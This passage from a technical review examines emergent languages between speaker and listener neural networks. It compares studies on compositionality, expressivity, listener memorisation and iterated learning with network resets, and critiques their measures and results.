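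These results fit better with the narrower explanation that listeners learn quickly when pieces of a message recur in many messages and each piece gives part of the required answer by itself. Single words or letters do this in an ordinary compositional language, and pairs of neighbouring letters do it in the running-sum language. In the entangled language, single symbols recur but reveal neither attribute, and the pair that reveals both occurs in only one message. When words overlap completely, a single letter depends on all the attributes and gives almost no information about any one of them. The task and the coding of the objects determine what counts as part of the answer, which is why the entangled language became easy when listeners had to output sums and differences. The architecture determines which pieces a listener can readily use. A compositional language meets the condition in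 an ordinary reconstruction game with separately coded attributes, but a language that people would call irregular may have more useful pieces for a listener that has to compare unordered sets.

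## Languages that networks invent for themselves

In the simplest experiments on emergent languages, an untrained speaker network and an untrained listener network learn to play a game together and keep the same partner throughout. These pairs resemble the closed pairs of people, who ended up with an unrelated word for each picture. If the trade-off holds for networks, their languages should be expressive enough for the game but not especially compositional, because no newcomer ever has to learn them.

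### Constraints that leave one solution

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a question-and-answer game about 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or solid). One network, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with another. After both rounds, the questioner named the two values. The networks trained on 80% of the objects and, in every version of the game, learned to play almost perfectly on those objects.

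When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer's replies mostly did not depend on the questions. Its two replies together formed a code for the whole object, and some objects had more than one code. For example, the code for a red filled triangle was either 14 and 31 or 40 and 1. The networks had no shared codes for objects they had not trained on, and they succeeded with these objects only 25.6% of the time.

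Kottur and colleagues then gave the questioner three symbols, one for each attribute, and the answerer twelve, one for each value, but the networks still didn't use them that way. The questioner conveyed both attributes with its first symbol, and the answerer spread the 16 possible pairs of values over combinations of its two replies, so that the second reply meant nothing without the first. This language worked better for unseen objects, but it failed when a pair of values was new.

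A compositional language developed only when the answerer had just four symbols and the researchers erased its memory between rounds. Each question then stood for one attribute, and each reply stood for one value of that attribute. When the question was about colour, for example, 1 always meant blue.

These constraints nearly determine the result. Suppose the questions depend only on which attributes the questioner needs. An answerer without memory gives the same reply whenever it receives the same question, so the questioner must ask two different ones. When it needs the colour and the shape, the two replies can form 16 combinations, one for each pair of colour and shape, so neither reply can also depend on the style. To learn the colour and the style, the questioner must use a different pair of its three symbols, and neither of those replies can depend on the shape. The symbol that both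 pairs share can therefore only be a question about colour. Kottur and colleagues thus showed that networks can find a compositional language when almost no other language works, but not that they tend to develop one when other languages would work too.

### How much the listener's task demands

In a referential game with two candidates, an ambiguous message causes trouble only if it fits both. In a world of 10,000 objects with four attributes of ten values each, a language that names only the first attribute has ten messages, each fitting 1,000 objects. The wrong candidate fits the message in only about 10% of rounds, and the listener guesses correctly in half of those, so the speaker and listener succeed about 95% of the time. If all 10,000 objects are candidates, they succeed with the same language in one round in a thousand.

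Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, trained pairs of networks in this world with between 2 and 10,000 candidates. The networks could choose from a million possible messages, but their languages became more ambiguous as the number of candidates fell:

| Candidates | Distinct messages for 10,000 objects (average) |
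|---|---|
| 2 | 2,872 |
| 10 | 8,566 |
| 100 | 9,548 |
| 1,000 | 9,802 |
| 10,000 | 9,857 |

Even with two candidates, the networks used far more messages than they needed. With 40 messages, each covering 250 objects, they would have won almost 99% of rounds. Guo and colleagues also reason that 40 would be enough, one for each attribute value, because two objects always differ in at least one attribute. This isn't quite right, since the speaker doesn't see the other candidate and can't know which attribute to mention. When the networks trained with the loss function from earlier studies, their languages shrank to fewer than 500 messages in games with up to 100 candidates.

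Guo and colleagues measured expressivity by transfer, because counting messages doesn't show how useful a language is for other tasks. They recorded a pair's message for every object, trained a new listener on 90% of these messages in a different game, with more or fewer candidates, and tested it on the other 10%. One language is more expressive than another if new listeners do better with it in some games and no worse in the rest.

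Guo and colleagues expected expressivity to depend on two properties of the context, the set of candidates. A context is more complex if it is likely to include objects similar to the target. The chance that at least one other candidate differs from the target in only one attribute is about 0.4% with two candidates, 30% with a hundred and 98% with a thousand. A context is unpredictable if the other candidates shown with an object change from one round of training to the next. With two candidates they nearly always change, with a thousand about 90% are new each time, and with all 10,000 they never change. The word "T-shirt" is enough to identify a striped T-shirt if the other candidates are always cups, but if a plain T-shirt may be among them, the message has to mention the stripes every time, because the speaker can't see the other candidates.

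More candidates thus make the context more complex but less unpredictable. To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues also trained pairs with fixed groups of candidates, which removed the unpredictability. Languages from larger fixed groups transferred better than those from smaller ones, and languages from changing groups transferred better than those from fixed groups of the same size. When the groups changed, the best languages in every test came from games with 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 candidates, and languages from games with 7,500 or 10,000 were worse.

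The decline beyond 5,000 candidates may have another cause. The number of candidates was also the number of objects the networks processed in each training step, which can affect learning on its own. The comparison between fixed and changing groups of equal size avoids this problem.

The transfer measure also mixes expressivity with learnability. It scores a new listener's accuracy on unseen meanings, which is one of the senses of learnability distinguished at the start, and a holistic language would do badly on it even if it were perfectly unambiguous. This is why the languages from games with 10,000 candidates could have slightly more distinct messages than those from games with 1,000 and still count as less expressive. For expressivity in the narrower sense, the experiment shows that ambiguity survives when the listener has few candidates. Guo and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 candidates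 in large worlds, or a tenth of all objects in small ones, whereas many earlier studies used between 2 and 20.

The earlier *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) found the same difference between the two standard games. In a world of 216 objects, it compared languages from a referential game with two candidates and languages from a reconstruction game. New listeners did equally well with either set in the referential game, but clearly better with the reconstruction game's languages in the reconstruction game. The paper is unclear about which game produces more compositional languages, because its text names the referential game and the caption to the curves names the reconstruction game.

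### Accuracy without compositional structure

In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues used the reconstruction game to test whether networks that can communicate about new objects do so with compositional languages. The objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and there were always at least as many possible messages as objects. In most settings, they trained ten pairs of networks. They held back 10% of the objects for testing and analysed only pairs that got more than 99.9% of the training objects right.

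Accuracy on unseen objects depended mainly on the total number of objects, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The pairs failed on every unseen object when there were 100 objects (two attributes with ten values each), but were right almost every time when there were 10,000 (two attributes with 100 values each).

The larger worlds also provided more training examples, so Chaabouni and colleagues ran another test with 10,000 objects from each of several worlds of different sizes. The networks reached 92.7% on unseen objects when each attribute had 100 values, 66.7% with 140 values, and only 22.8% with 200. When there are 100 values, a typical value of one attribute occurs in training with 90 different values of the other, compared with only about 45 when there are 200. The networks apparently need to be trained on each value in many combinations before they treat it as a separate part.

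Kottur and colleagues blamed an excess of symbols for their networks' failure on unseen objects, but their world had only 64 objects. Chaabouni and colleagues found that in large worlds a surplus of possible messages did no harm, and that the networks even needed one. In worlds with at least 625 objects, the smallest number of possible messages with which any pair succeeded averaged 5.9 times the number of objects. A compositional language needs no such surplus, so none of the successful languages was as compact as it could have been.

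Chaabouni and colleagues then compared each language's accuracy on unseen objects with its compositionality. They measured compositionality by topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, which resembles positional disentanglement but ignores a symbol's position in the message. Accuracy and compositionality were significantly correlated on at least one measure in only 4 of 141 settings.

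Chance alone could produce that many, since about four of the 423 correlations (three measures in each of 141 settings) would pass the 1% threshold if no link existed. But the test would also have missed a moderate link, because with only ten pairs in a setting, a correlation must be about 0.8 to pass.

Stronger evidence comes from a setting with many successful pairs, where objects had two attributes with 100 possible values each and messages had three symbols. Among languages with more than 98% accuracy on unseen objects, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64. A language can therefore work for new objects even if these measures detect almost no structure in it.

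Chaabouni and colleagues tested two of these languages by shuffling symbols between messages and giving the altered messages to the trained listener. In one language, with a positional disentanglement of 0.70, the third symbol mostly encoded the first attribute. When the other two symbols were shuffled, the listener still got this attribute right 89% of the time. The second symbol encoded the second attribute, though less reliably, and the first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities in both. In the other language, which scored 0.05, every symbol carried some information about both attributes. With only one symbol intact, the listener got each attribute right at most 8% of the time. With intact messages, the listener was more than 99% accurate on unseen objects in both languages.

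Languages with a separate position for each attribute usually worked for new objects, though networks could also achieve this in other ways. Of the languages with a positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% reached an accuracy of more than 80% on unseen objects, compared with only 11% of those with a topographic similarity above 0.5.

### New listeners for finished languages

Compositional structure may matter to someone who has to learn a language even if it makes little difference to the pair that invented it. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by freezing trained speakers, so that their languages could no longer change, and training new listeners on their messages. Networks had developed these languages, unlike the hand-written ones that Li and Bowling had used. Each speaker taught three new listeners of each of three types: a GRU with 500 units, identical to the original listener; a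 GRU with 50 units; and a feedforward network that received the whole message at once.

Learning speed was the area under the curve of training accuracy. The table gives its rank correlation with positional disentanglement, and that of accuracy on unseen meanings, for the setting with three-symbol messages:

| New listener | Learning speed | Accuracy on unseen meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 500 units | 0.87 | 0.80 |
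| GRU, 50 units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Feedforward, 500 units | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The other two measures of compositionality gave almost the same numbers. New listeners therefore learned the more compositional languages faster and understood more unseen messages in them, even when the new listeners had a different architecture from the original listener.

The size of the effect depended on the alphabet size and message length. The feedforward listener's correlation for learning speed was 0.35 here, but 0.74 when the alphabet had 50 symbols instead of 100. With messages of twelve symbols from an alphabet of 50, positional disentanglement had no significant correlation with learning speed for any of the listeners. Longer messages leave more room for redundancy, which may help a listener in ways unrelated to compositional structure.

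Chaabouni and colleagues included only speakers whose original listeners had understood at least 80% of unseen messages. Every language they tested was therefore already usable for new objects, and those closest to an arbitrary list were left out. The correlations between a language's regularity and how listeners fare with it can't be extended to emergent languages in general. The researchers also didn't assign structure to languages at random, so languages that scored higher may have had other advantages. Experiments that shuffle a hand-written language rule this out. The results of both kinds of experiment favour compositional languages, but neither kind measured how few examples a listener needs.

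The original listeners had understood new messages about equally well whether or not the language was compositional, but for new listeners it made a large difference. Joint training must have helped the original listener with irregular languages, perhaps because the speaker had adapted its messages to what that listener already understood. The original game did not reward a speaker for being easy for other listeners to learn from. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that compositional structure, which they compare to a dominant gene, may arise by chance and then spread because it is easy to pass on.

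### Spare capacity

The networks' spare capacity could explain the lack of structure. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a testable prediction in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*. For 25 objects with five shapes and five colours, a holistic language requires 25 stored entries and a compositional one only 10. But the compositional language needs slightly longer messages, because 5 binary digits can distinguish 25 objects, while naming the shape and colour separately takes 3 digits each, or 6 in total. A network with too few weights should therefore fail altogether, one with a moderate number should find the compositional language, and one with very many should memorise.

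Resnick and colleagues tested this with a million objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. Messages were strings of 19 to 25 binary digits. Telling a million objects apart takes at least 20 digits, and a compositional language with separate digits for each attribute needs 24. The networks had between about 72,000 and 1.5 million weights.

The prediction held at the low end of network capacity. With 24-digit messages, even small networks could learn a perfectly compositional language. Shorter messages can't fit such a language, and only larger networks succeeded with them. Compositional languages therefore took less capacity than others. Small networks were also less reliable, and some training runs failed however long the messages were.

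Resnick and colleagues did not find the predicted upper limit, a size above which networks generally memorise their examples. One exception was a network with 971,400 weights, which got every training object right and every validation object wrong, as a network that had memorised its examples would. They suggest that even their largest networks may have been too small to store so many examples, or that this type of network is somewhat biased towards compositional solutions.

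The speaker and listener in this experiment learned together by gradient descent through a smoothed version of the messages, without reward-based training for the speaker, so the result may not carry over to other set-ups. It is still evidence against spare capacity as a complete explanation. Chaabouni and colleagues provide more evidence against it. They found that smaller networks still failed on unseen objects in the world of 100 objects, and larger networks still succeeded in the world of 10,000.

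### Listeners that memorise while speakers adapt

*Emergent Communication* locates the problem in the listener's training. Its argument rests on the two components of the loss mentioned earlier. In a reconstruction game, the loss for one round is −log q, where q is the probability that the listener gave to the correct object. Let p be the probability that an ideal listener would have given to it, one that knew exactly how the speaker chooses its messages and applied Bayes' rule. Then

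−log q = −log p + log(p/q).

The information term is the average of −log p over all rounds. It measures how uncertain even an ideal listener remains after receiving the messages, and it is zero when the language is unambiguous. The co-adaptation term is the average of log(p/q), and it measures how far the actual listener is from the ideal one.

In the world of four objects, an untrained listener that gives each object a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits with any language. With the colour-only language, even an ideal listener could only narrow the choice to two objects, so the loss consists of 1 bit of information and 1 bit of co-adaptation. With an unambiguous language, both bits are co-adaptation, because each message identifies one object and the listener only has to learn to read the messages.

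Only the speaker can reduce the information term, but both networks can reduce the co-adaptation term. The listener does so by learning the language, and the speaker by choosing messages that the listener can already interpret. If a half-trained listener has begun to connect an initial a with blue, the speaker will do better if its message for the blue circle also starts with a. An ordinary game between two networks therefore creates some pressure for learnability, and the paper relates its two terms to the trade-off between expressivity and learnability. But this pressure ends once the listener has memorised the message for every training object, because the speaker then gains nothing from being more systematic.

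The experiments used a million objects with six attributes, of which the networks saw only 4,000 in training. In the standard procedure, the information term fell to almost zero for both training and unseen objects, so the speaker's messages distinguished even objects it had never described. The co-adaptation term, however, fell for training objects and rose for unseen ones. The language was expressive enough, but the listener had learned to interpret only part of it. Removing the co-adaptation term from the speaker's objective lowered accuracy on unseen objects by 15 percentage points, which confirms that adapting to the listener improves the language.

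They then varied how thoroughly the listener learned. In one version, an untrained listener replaced the old one after every update of the speaker and trained only until its accuracy on a separate set of objects stopped improving. Another version kept the same listener throughout but made memorising harder, by penalising large weights and removing a component called layer normalisation. The researchers trained a fresh listener on each finished language to measure accuracy on unseen objects:

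| Listener during training | Accuracy on unseen objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Trained continuously, memorising made harder | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Replaced after each update, stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |

The middle row matters most for pairs that stay together. The best result came from a procedure that constantly brings in new learners, so that result can't separate the effect of less memorising from that of newcomers. But accuracy also rose from 0.58 to 0.87 without any newcomers, which suggests that memorising by the listener is a separate problem. Similar changes to the speaker did not bring similar improvements.

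The paper suggests that this explains the missing correlation in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues. If all listeners memorise to about the same degree, all languages get similar scores, leaving little variation to correlate. When the researchers varied how long each new listener trained, from too little to too much, accuracy and topographic similarity rose and fell together. However, this correlation is between training procedures, while the earlier one was between pairs trained in the same way. Less memorising could raise both quantities without either affecting the other. With photographs instead of lists of attributes, stopping the listener early again improved accuracy, but the gains did not come with higher topographic similarity.

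### Synonyms and free word order

All these comparisons depend on the usual measures being able to identify a compositional language, which Conklin and Smith dispute in a 2023 paper that forms a chapter of *Information Structure in Mappings*. They point out that natural languages are full of variation. English has several verbs for "love", the word "bank" has several meanings, and Basque allows the same sentence in different word orders, yet speakers can still combine words to express new meanings.

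A small example shows how much variation can lower a score. Suppose a means blue, b red, c box and d circle, and the colour comes first. The messages for the four objects are then ac, bc, ad and bd, and the topographic similarity is 1. If only the message for the red box is reversed, to cb, anyone who knows what the four letters mean still understands everything, but the topographic similarity drops to 0.5, because cb is two edits away from ac and from bd instead of one.

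Conklin and Smith therefore measure variation separately from compositionality, on scales from 0 (perfectly regular) to about 1 (random):

- Synonymy is the degree to which different characters can express the same part of a meaning. If "loves" is always the same character in some position, its synonymy is 0. If two of 26 characters are equally common in its most regular position, it is 0.21.
- Homonymy is the degree to which one character can express different parts of meanings.
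- Word-order freedom is high if a role, such as the subject, has no fixed place in the message.
- Entanglement is high if the same positions express several roles at once.

They trained speakers and listeners on 15,625 meanings, each with a subject, a verb and an object, in a reconstruction game much like that of Chaabouni and colleagues. Besides an ordinary test on held-out meanings, they used a harder one whose combinations differed systematically from those in training. These are the averages of 20 runs for each size of network:

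| Units per hidden layer | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, harder test | Average variation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 |

A perfectly regular language scores only 0.62 on topographic similarity in this set-up, so values around 0.2 are less poor than they look. Larger networks developed more variable languages, which is consistent with the hypothesis that spare capacity weakens the pressure towards regularity. But the extra variation did not make the languages less accurate.

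Conklin and Smith conclude that compositional languages reliably emerge, though with variation. But they treat success with unseen meanings as the sign that a language is compositional. By that standard, the conclusion follows from the accuracy figures alone, and no language could generalise without counting as compositional. Kharitonov and Baroni's hand-built languages show that the inference is unsafe, since their listeners could generalise from messages that mixed the speaker's attributes if the task required the same mixture. High entanglement can also count against compositionality. It averaged 0.80 in the largest networks, and even by the thesis's own account, a language in which every position encodes every role would not be compositional. More direct evidence of compositionality comes from the small network with the freest word order. Its language usually had the verb at the beginning,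 the subject in the middle and the object at the end, a loose order that the usual measures would undervalue.

Galke and Raviv accept the argument and attribute the missing correlation between compositionality and accuracy to a flaw in topographic similarity. The data don't quite support this. More regular languages did better on the harder test early in training, but by the end the link had faded for both the new and old measures. It seems more likely that a language needs a certain amount of regularity to work for unseen meanings and gains little from any more. Free word order can't be the whole explanation either, because the bag-of-symbols measure ignores order and Chaabouni and colleagues found no consistent link between that measure and accuracy.

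Researchers disagree about how widely the new measures apply. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of artificial languages used by people and large language models, adopts the measures of synonymy, homonymy and word order because topographic similarity can be low for a compositional language with varied word order. Elberg and colleagues tried all four measures on languages for describing images and judged that they define regularity too narrowly when there are far more possible messages than objects.

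Variation makes a language harder for a new listener to learn, even if the language is compositional underneath, because every synonym is one more thing to learn. Synonyms also lower scores on the measures that correlated with learning speed, with correlations of up to 0.87. If these measures track regularity rather than compositionality, as Conklin and Smith argue, then regularity is what correlated with faster learning in new listeners. A speaker and listener that stay together have little to gain from regularity, because the listener has already learned the synonyms and the speaker can go on using them.

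## Training in which learners are replaced

Researchers can create pressure for a regular language by resetting the speaker or listener partway through training, which means giving it new random weights. The reset network doesn't know the language, so the pair loses rounds while that network learns it, and loses fewer when the language is quick to learn.

This pressure is artificial, since the game doesn't require agents to leave. In most network experiments, it also favors languages that can be learned quickly rather than from few distinct examples, because a new network can usually train on every object, but only for a limited number of steps.

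Ease of learning is only one possible reason a language becomes more structured after resets. A reset also disrupts an established language and removes a network that may have memorised its training examples. Few experiments include the controls that would separate these causes.

### One speaker and fifty listeners

Li and Bowling kept the same speaker throughout and replaced only its listener. The speaker played the 32-object game with 50 listeners in turn, for 6,000 training steps each. For comparison, other speakers kept one listener for all 300,000 steps. Li and Bowling ran both versions 1,000 times. Agents communicated well after about 6,000 steps, and both versions ended with a success rate of about 97%.

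The average topographic similarity rose to 0.59 during training with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. Li and Bowling also taught the languages to new listeners at several points during training. The languages became faster to teach over time with resets and slower to teach without them.

The average gain was modest, and most languages remained far from perfectly regular. One of the better languages from training with resets had a similarity of 0.97. The best one without resets reached 0.83 and used "gh" for both green and pink triangles. Li and Bowling found the same trends with 512 objects and 15,000 steps per listener.

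Li and Bowling expected a group of listeners with different amounts of experience to strengthen the effect, but it weakened it. Each listener lasted 6,000 steps, and replacements were staggered, so a group of ten gained a new listener every 600 steps. Similarity reached 0.57 with two listeners and about 0.56 with ten. When they replaced the whole group at once, it reached 0.59 for both group sizes. The staggered group of ten included about 500 listeners over the course of training, ten times as many as the single-listener version, but produced less structure.

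Li and Bowling explain this by the speaker's reward, which is averaged over all its listeners. When the speaker has only one listener, replacing it cuts success to 20%, the level of random guessing. With staggered replacement, success drops only to about 55% in a group of two and 82% in a group of ten. The speaker also receives a small entropy bonus for varying its messages unpredictably. While the language works well, varying it loses more reward than the bonus adds. When success collapses, the bonus matters more relative to that loss, and the speaker tries other messages. The speaker's measured unpredictability jumped sharply after abrupt resets, but not in the staggered group of ten. With half the entropy bonus, resets had little effect on how easy the languages were to teach.

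Newcomers alone were therefore not enough, because the speaker also had to abandon some of its habits. The extra structure has two possible explanations. New listeners may learn regular messages sooner, so the speaker gets more reward for using them. Alternatively, any disruption might help by letting the speaker change a language it had settled on too early. Ren and colleagues observed that similarity rises at the beginning of training with or without resets, so repeated fresh starts could help for this reason alone. Raising the entropy bonus every 6,000 steps while keeping the same listener would test the second explanation, but Li and Bowling's experiments don't include that control.

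### Three phases of neural iterated learning

Ren and colleagues replaced the speaker as well, in a procedure they call neural iterated learning. It runs for 80 generations or more, and each generation has three phases.

1. In the learning phase, both networks start with random weights. The speaker learns by supervised learning from a list of objects and messages that the previous speaker produced. Its weights then stay fixed while the new listener learns to interpret its messages by reward.
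2. In the interaction phase, the two networks play the referential game, and both adjust their weights by reward. Ambiguous messages often fail, so this phase tends to remove them.
3. In the transmission phase, the speaker produces messages for the objects, and the program saves them as the list for the next generation.

The first list is random. According to Ren and colleagues, the learning phase then adds structure because a speaker whose training stops early produces messages that are more regular than the list it learned from. The game rewards all unambiguous languages equally, so on average interaction should neither add nor remove structure. Transmission copies the result, so the next generation starts from a slightly more regular list. Ren and colleagues don't prove that the learning phase adds structure, but they consider it very likely if the speaker trains for a suitable time.

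With 64 objects and two-letter messages, one final language from training without resets had a similarity of 0.23, and one from training with resets had a similarity of 0.93. In the second language, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape for 61 of the 64 objects. The three exceptions are the green triangle, which has the same message as the green circle, and the red capsule and yellow star, whose messages are swapped.

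Ren and colleagues also tested whether the interaction phase can keep a language expressive. They added enough examples of a degenerate language to each list to make up more than half of it. The chain still produced much more structured languages than training without resets did, and its agents understood unseen objects better. This agrees with the original claim that communication prevents the collapse that learning alone would cause.

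### How much the speaker should learn

Ren and colleagues varied the number of rounds a new speaker spent learning its predecessor's language. These are averages over the last ten of 80 generations:

| Rounds of learning | Success in the game | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| 200 | 0.828 | 0.706 |
| 800 | 0.951 | 0.886 |
| 2,000 | 0.952 | 0.936 |
| 5,000 | 0.955 | 0.889 |
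| 8,000 | 0.949 | 0.837 |

After 100 rounds, a speaker has learned almost nothing, so each generation practically starts over. Between 100 and 8,000 rounds, it learns the regular parts of the language but not all the exceptions. By 8,000 rounds, it has also learned most of the exceptions and passes them on. Ren and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 rounds for the speaker and 100 to 200 batches of examples for the listener.

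Even with 8,000 rounds, similarity was far above the roughly 0.3 reported for training without resets. Stopping early therefore improves the result, but chains can develop considerable structure without it. Larger alphabets also only partly reduced the effect. With two-letter messages, similarity fell from 0.99 for an alphabet of eight letters to 0.79 for one of 72, while accuracy on unseen objects stayed above 80%.

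The explanation depends on speakers learning regular parts first, which doesn't happen in every set-up. Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023) looked for a phase in which a new speaker's messages are more structured than those it is learning from, but found none with either supervised learning or learning by reward (*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*). Their result may differ from others because of the size of their set-up, which had a million possible objects and ten-symbol messages. A chain can't rely on early stopping to add structure if its speakers never go through such a phase.

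Limiting training time is also a loose substitute for the original transmission bottleneck, which limits the number of examples. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024), in *An iterated learning model of language change*, returned to limiting examples. In each generation, a tutor shows a pupil the signals for a limited set of random meanings. The pupil has one network for turning meanings into signals and another for the reverse. It trains each network on the tutor's examples. It also trains the two together, without the tutor, by turning meanings into signals and back. This joint training succeeds only if different meanings get different signals, so it favours expressive languages even without a conversation partner.

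Bunyan and colleagues found that the effective size of the bottleneck grows linearly with the dimension of the space of meanings and signals. If each dimension is an attribute with two values, going from ten dimensions to twenty increases the number of meanings from 1,024 to about a million, while the bottleneck only doubles. The number of examples needed would grow even more slowly for the ideal learner of the coverage argument, which knows the parts of the language in advance. It could express an expected 90% of the meanings after 7 examples with ten attributes and after 8 with twenty.

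### Speaker resets and listener resets

Neural iterated learning replaces both networks, so Ren and colleagues also tried replacing only one of them. They held back 8, 16 or 32 of the 64 objects during training and measured accuracy on these afterwards:

| Networks reset | 8 held back | 16 held back | 32 held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| Listener only | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
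| Speaker only | 0.598 | 0.280 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.847 | 0.755 | 0.558 |

Accuracy on the training objects was at least 94% in every case. Resetting only listeners made almost no difference to accuracy on unseen objects, while resetting speakers improved it a lot when only eight objects were missing from training. These results seem to contradict the idea that pressure for compositional language comes from listeners.

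However, resetting the listener did matter when the speaker was also replaced. With 16 objects held back, it raised accuracy from 0.280 to 0.755. One possible reason is that a listener that is never reset trains on the same objects for all 80 generations and has ample time to memorise them. The 2022 paper *Emergent Communication* found that such memorising hurts listeners on unseen objects. A new listener may therefore score better because it has memorised less, even if the language is no better. Training identical new listeners on the final languages from all four conditions would show how much of the gain is due to the languages.

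The procedure also trains the two networks differently. A new speaker is given the correct message for each object, while a new listener learns from reward alone. Ren and colleagues warn that this difference affects any comparison of the two. Only the speaker's messages pass to the next generation, so a listener can influence the language only while the two networks play together. By then the listener has already learned to interpret the speaker's messages, which removes most of the pressure on the speaker that Li and Bowling had created.

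When Ren and colleagues left out the listener's preparation, similarity fell at the start of the interaction phase. Differences between the experiments may explain why Li and Bowling seemed to find the opposite. Ren and colleagues' speaker had only just learned a fairly regular language, which an untrained listener could easily disrupt. Li and Bowling used a speaker with an established, less regular language and measured similarity after each new listener had trained for 6,000 steps. Disruption may therefore help an irregular language but harm a regular one.

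The two studies' results agree more on structure than on accuracy. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, similarity was higher with any of the three kinds of reset than with none, so listener resets alone increased structure there too. But they didn't help with unseen objects, which Li and Bowling didn't test. Listeners can thus create some pressure towards structure, but the larger gains in neural iterated learning depend on replacing speakers. Ren and colleagues similarly link the speaker's faster learning to the pressure for simplicity, and the listener's better generalization to the pressure for expressivity.

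They also report a correlation of 0.93 between similarity and accuracy on unseen objects, across runs with different amounts of preparation for both networks. Some speakers in these runs had only 60 rounds of learning, and the table above shows that even 100 rounds can leave agents unable to play the game properly. Poor training could therefore have lowered both similarity and accuracy, producing a high correlation even if structure didn't help with unseen objects.

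### Listener resets and divided observations

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) used listener resets in a task with videos. Each video shows a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The ball's elasticity and friction can each take five values, which the speaker never receives. The speaker describes a ball in two symbols, each from a set of five, and the listener has to tell which of two balls is more elastic and which has more friction. The speaker trained with three listeners at once, and Kaszyński reset all three every 40 epochs.

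With resets, 54% of 80 runs produced a compositional language, which Kaszyński defined as one with positional disentanglement above 0.4, compared with 20% of runs without resets. This supports Li and Bowling's finding that replacing listeners can be enough to increase structure. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the resets from that of using a group of three listeners, so the group may have contributed too.

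The extra structure brought little benefit for unseen combinations of elasticity and friction. Kaszyński compares an accuracy of 79.3% with resets to 77.7% without, but the first figure is the average for only the runs that became compositional. The other runs with resets averaged 75.9%, which brings the average for all runs with resets to 77.7%, the same as training without them.

Dividing the observations among speakers had a much larger effect. Four speakers each saw two frames of a video and sent two symbols, instead of one speaker seeing all eight frames. All 80 runs became compositional, with an average disentanglement of 0.999, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose to 98.3%. Three speakers were enough for all 20 runs to become compositional.

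Kaszyński tested two other explanations for this improvement. Giving the four speakers random frames instead of consecutive ones made no significant difference, so the order of events was not the cause. A single speaker with four symbols produced compositional languages in only 35% of runs, and Kaszyński concludes that a larger message isn't enough. This control is incomplete because the four speakers send eight symbols in total, two each. But adding symbols made a single speaker less likely to develop a compositional language, so message size is an unlikely explanation.

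Neither control concerns learnability. All the four-speaker runs in these comparisons included listener resets, so we can't tell from them whether the resets were still necessary. Kaszyński calls iterated learning necessary in these experiments, but a fifth of the ordinary runs produced a compositional language without it. Independent speakers with partial views may have fewer ways of mixing the two properties, much as Kottur and colleagues' restrictions left their networks few alternatives.

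The effect on structure also appeared with videos of real falling objects, where the properties were mass and bounciness. With four speakers, nine of ten runs were compositional, compared with three of ten in the standard set-up. Accuracy on both properties was 52.8% with four speakers and 55.0% in the standard set-up, so the additional structure didn't improve communication.

### How newcomers are taught

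The effect of replacing speakers depends on how the new speaker learns from the old one. Cheng and colleagues trained new speakers to imitate several established speakers with different languages at once. Suppose that two teachers begin their messages for a blue box with a and b respectively, and the student chooses a with probability p and b otherwise. Supervised learning minimises the average loss

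−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½, so the student ends up mixing the two languages. If the student instead receives a reward of 1 for matching a teacher, its average reward is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever the value of p. The reward doesn't favour either language, so the student can settle on the one it begins to master first. An entropy bonus pulls p back towards ½.

The experiments matched this reasoning. The teachers came from 30 pairs of networks that had learned a reconstruction game, with similarities between 0.26 and 0.43. Students trained by supervised learning from two to five teachers gave all the languages roughly equal weight. Students trained by reward favoured the more compositional languages, though this preference weakened with a larger entropy bonus or more teachers. In neural iterated learning, the speaker has one teacher and is trained by supervised learning,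 so this kind of selection can't explain its results.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the selection to compositional languages being easier to learn, and they tested this with one teacher at a time. They call the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy "sample complexity", but it measures learning speed, because every epoch reuses the same examples. Languages with more structure, measured by topographic similarity, tended to take fewer epochs to learn. The correlation was −0.65 for speakers and −0.80 for listeners under supervised learning, and −0.66 and −0.60 when students were trained with reward.

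New listeners also learned faster from more accurate pairs, with a correlation of −0.72 between a pair's accuracy and the number of epochs a listener needed under supervised learning. Accuracy and similarity were correlated at 0.57. Cheng and colleagues argue that accuracy doesn't explain the advantage of structured languages because its correlation with learning speed is weaker than that of similarity, but the difference between −0.72 and −0.80 is too small to establish this. Positional disentanglement, another measure of structure, had no significant correlation with learning speed under supervised learning, although it had been the better-known predictor in the 2020 experiments with frozen speakers.

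Elberg and colleagues changed what the new speaker has to imitate. Their framework, CELEBI, adds three mechanisms to the training of agents that communicate about images:

- Progressive decoding makes the listener reconstruct the image after every symbol, so early symbols must already be informative.
- Final-state imitation lets a new speaker use different messages from its predecessor's, as long as the old listener reconstructs the same image from the complete message.
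- Pairwise distance maximization rewards a new speaker for giving different images very different messages.

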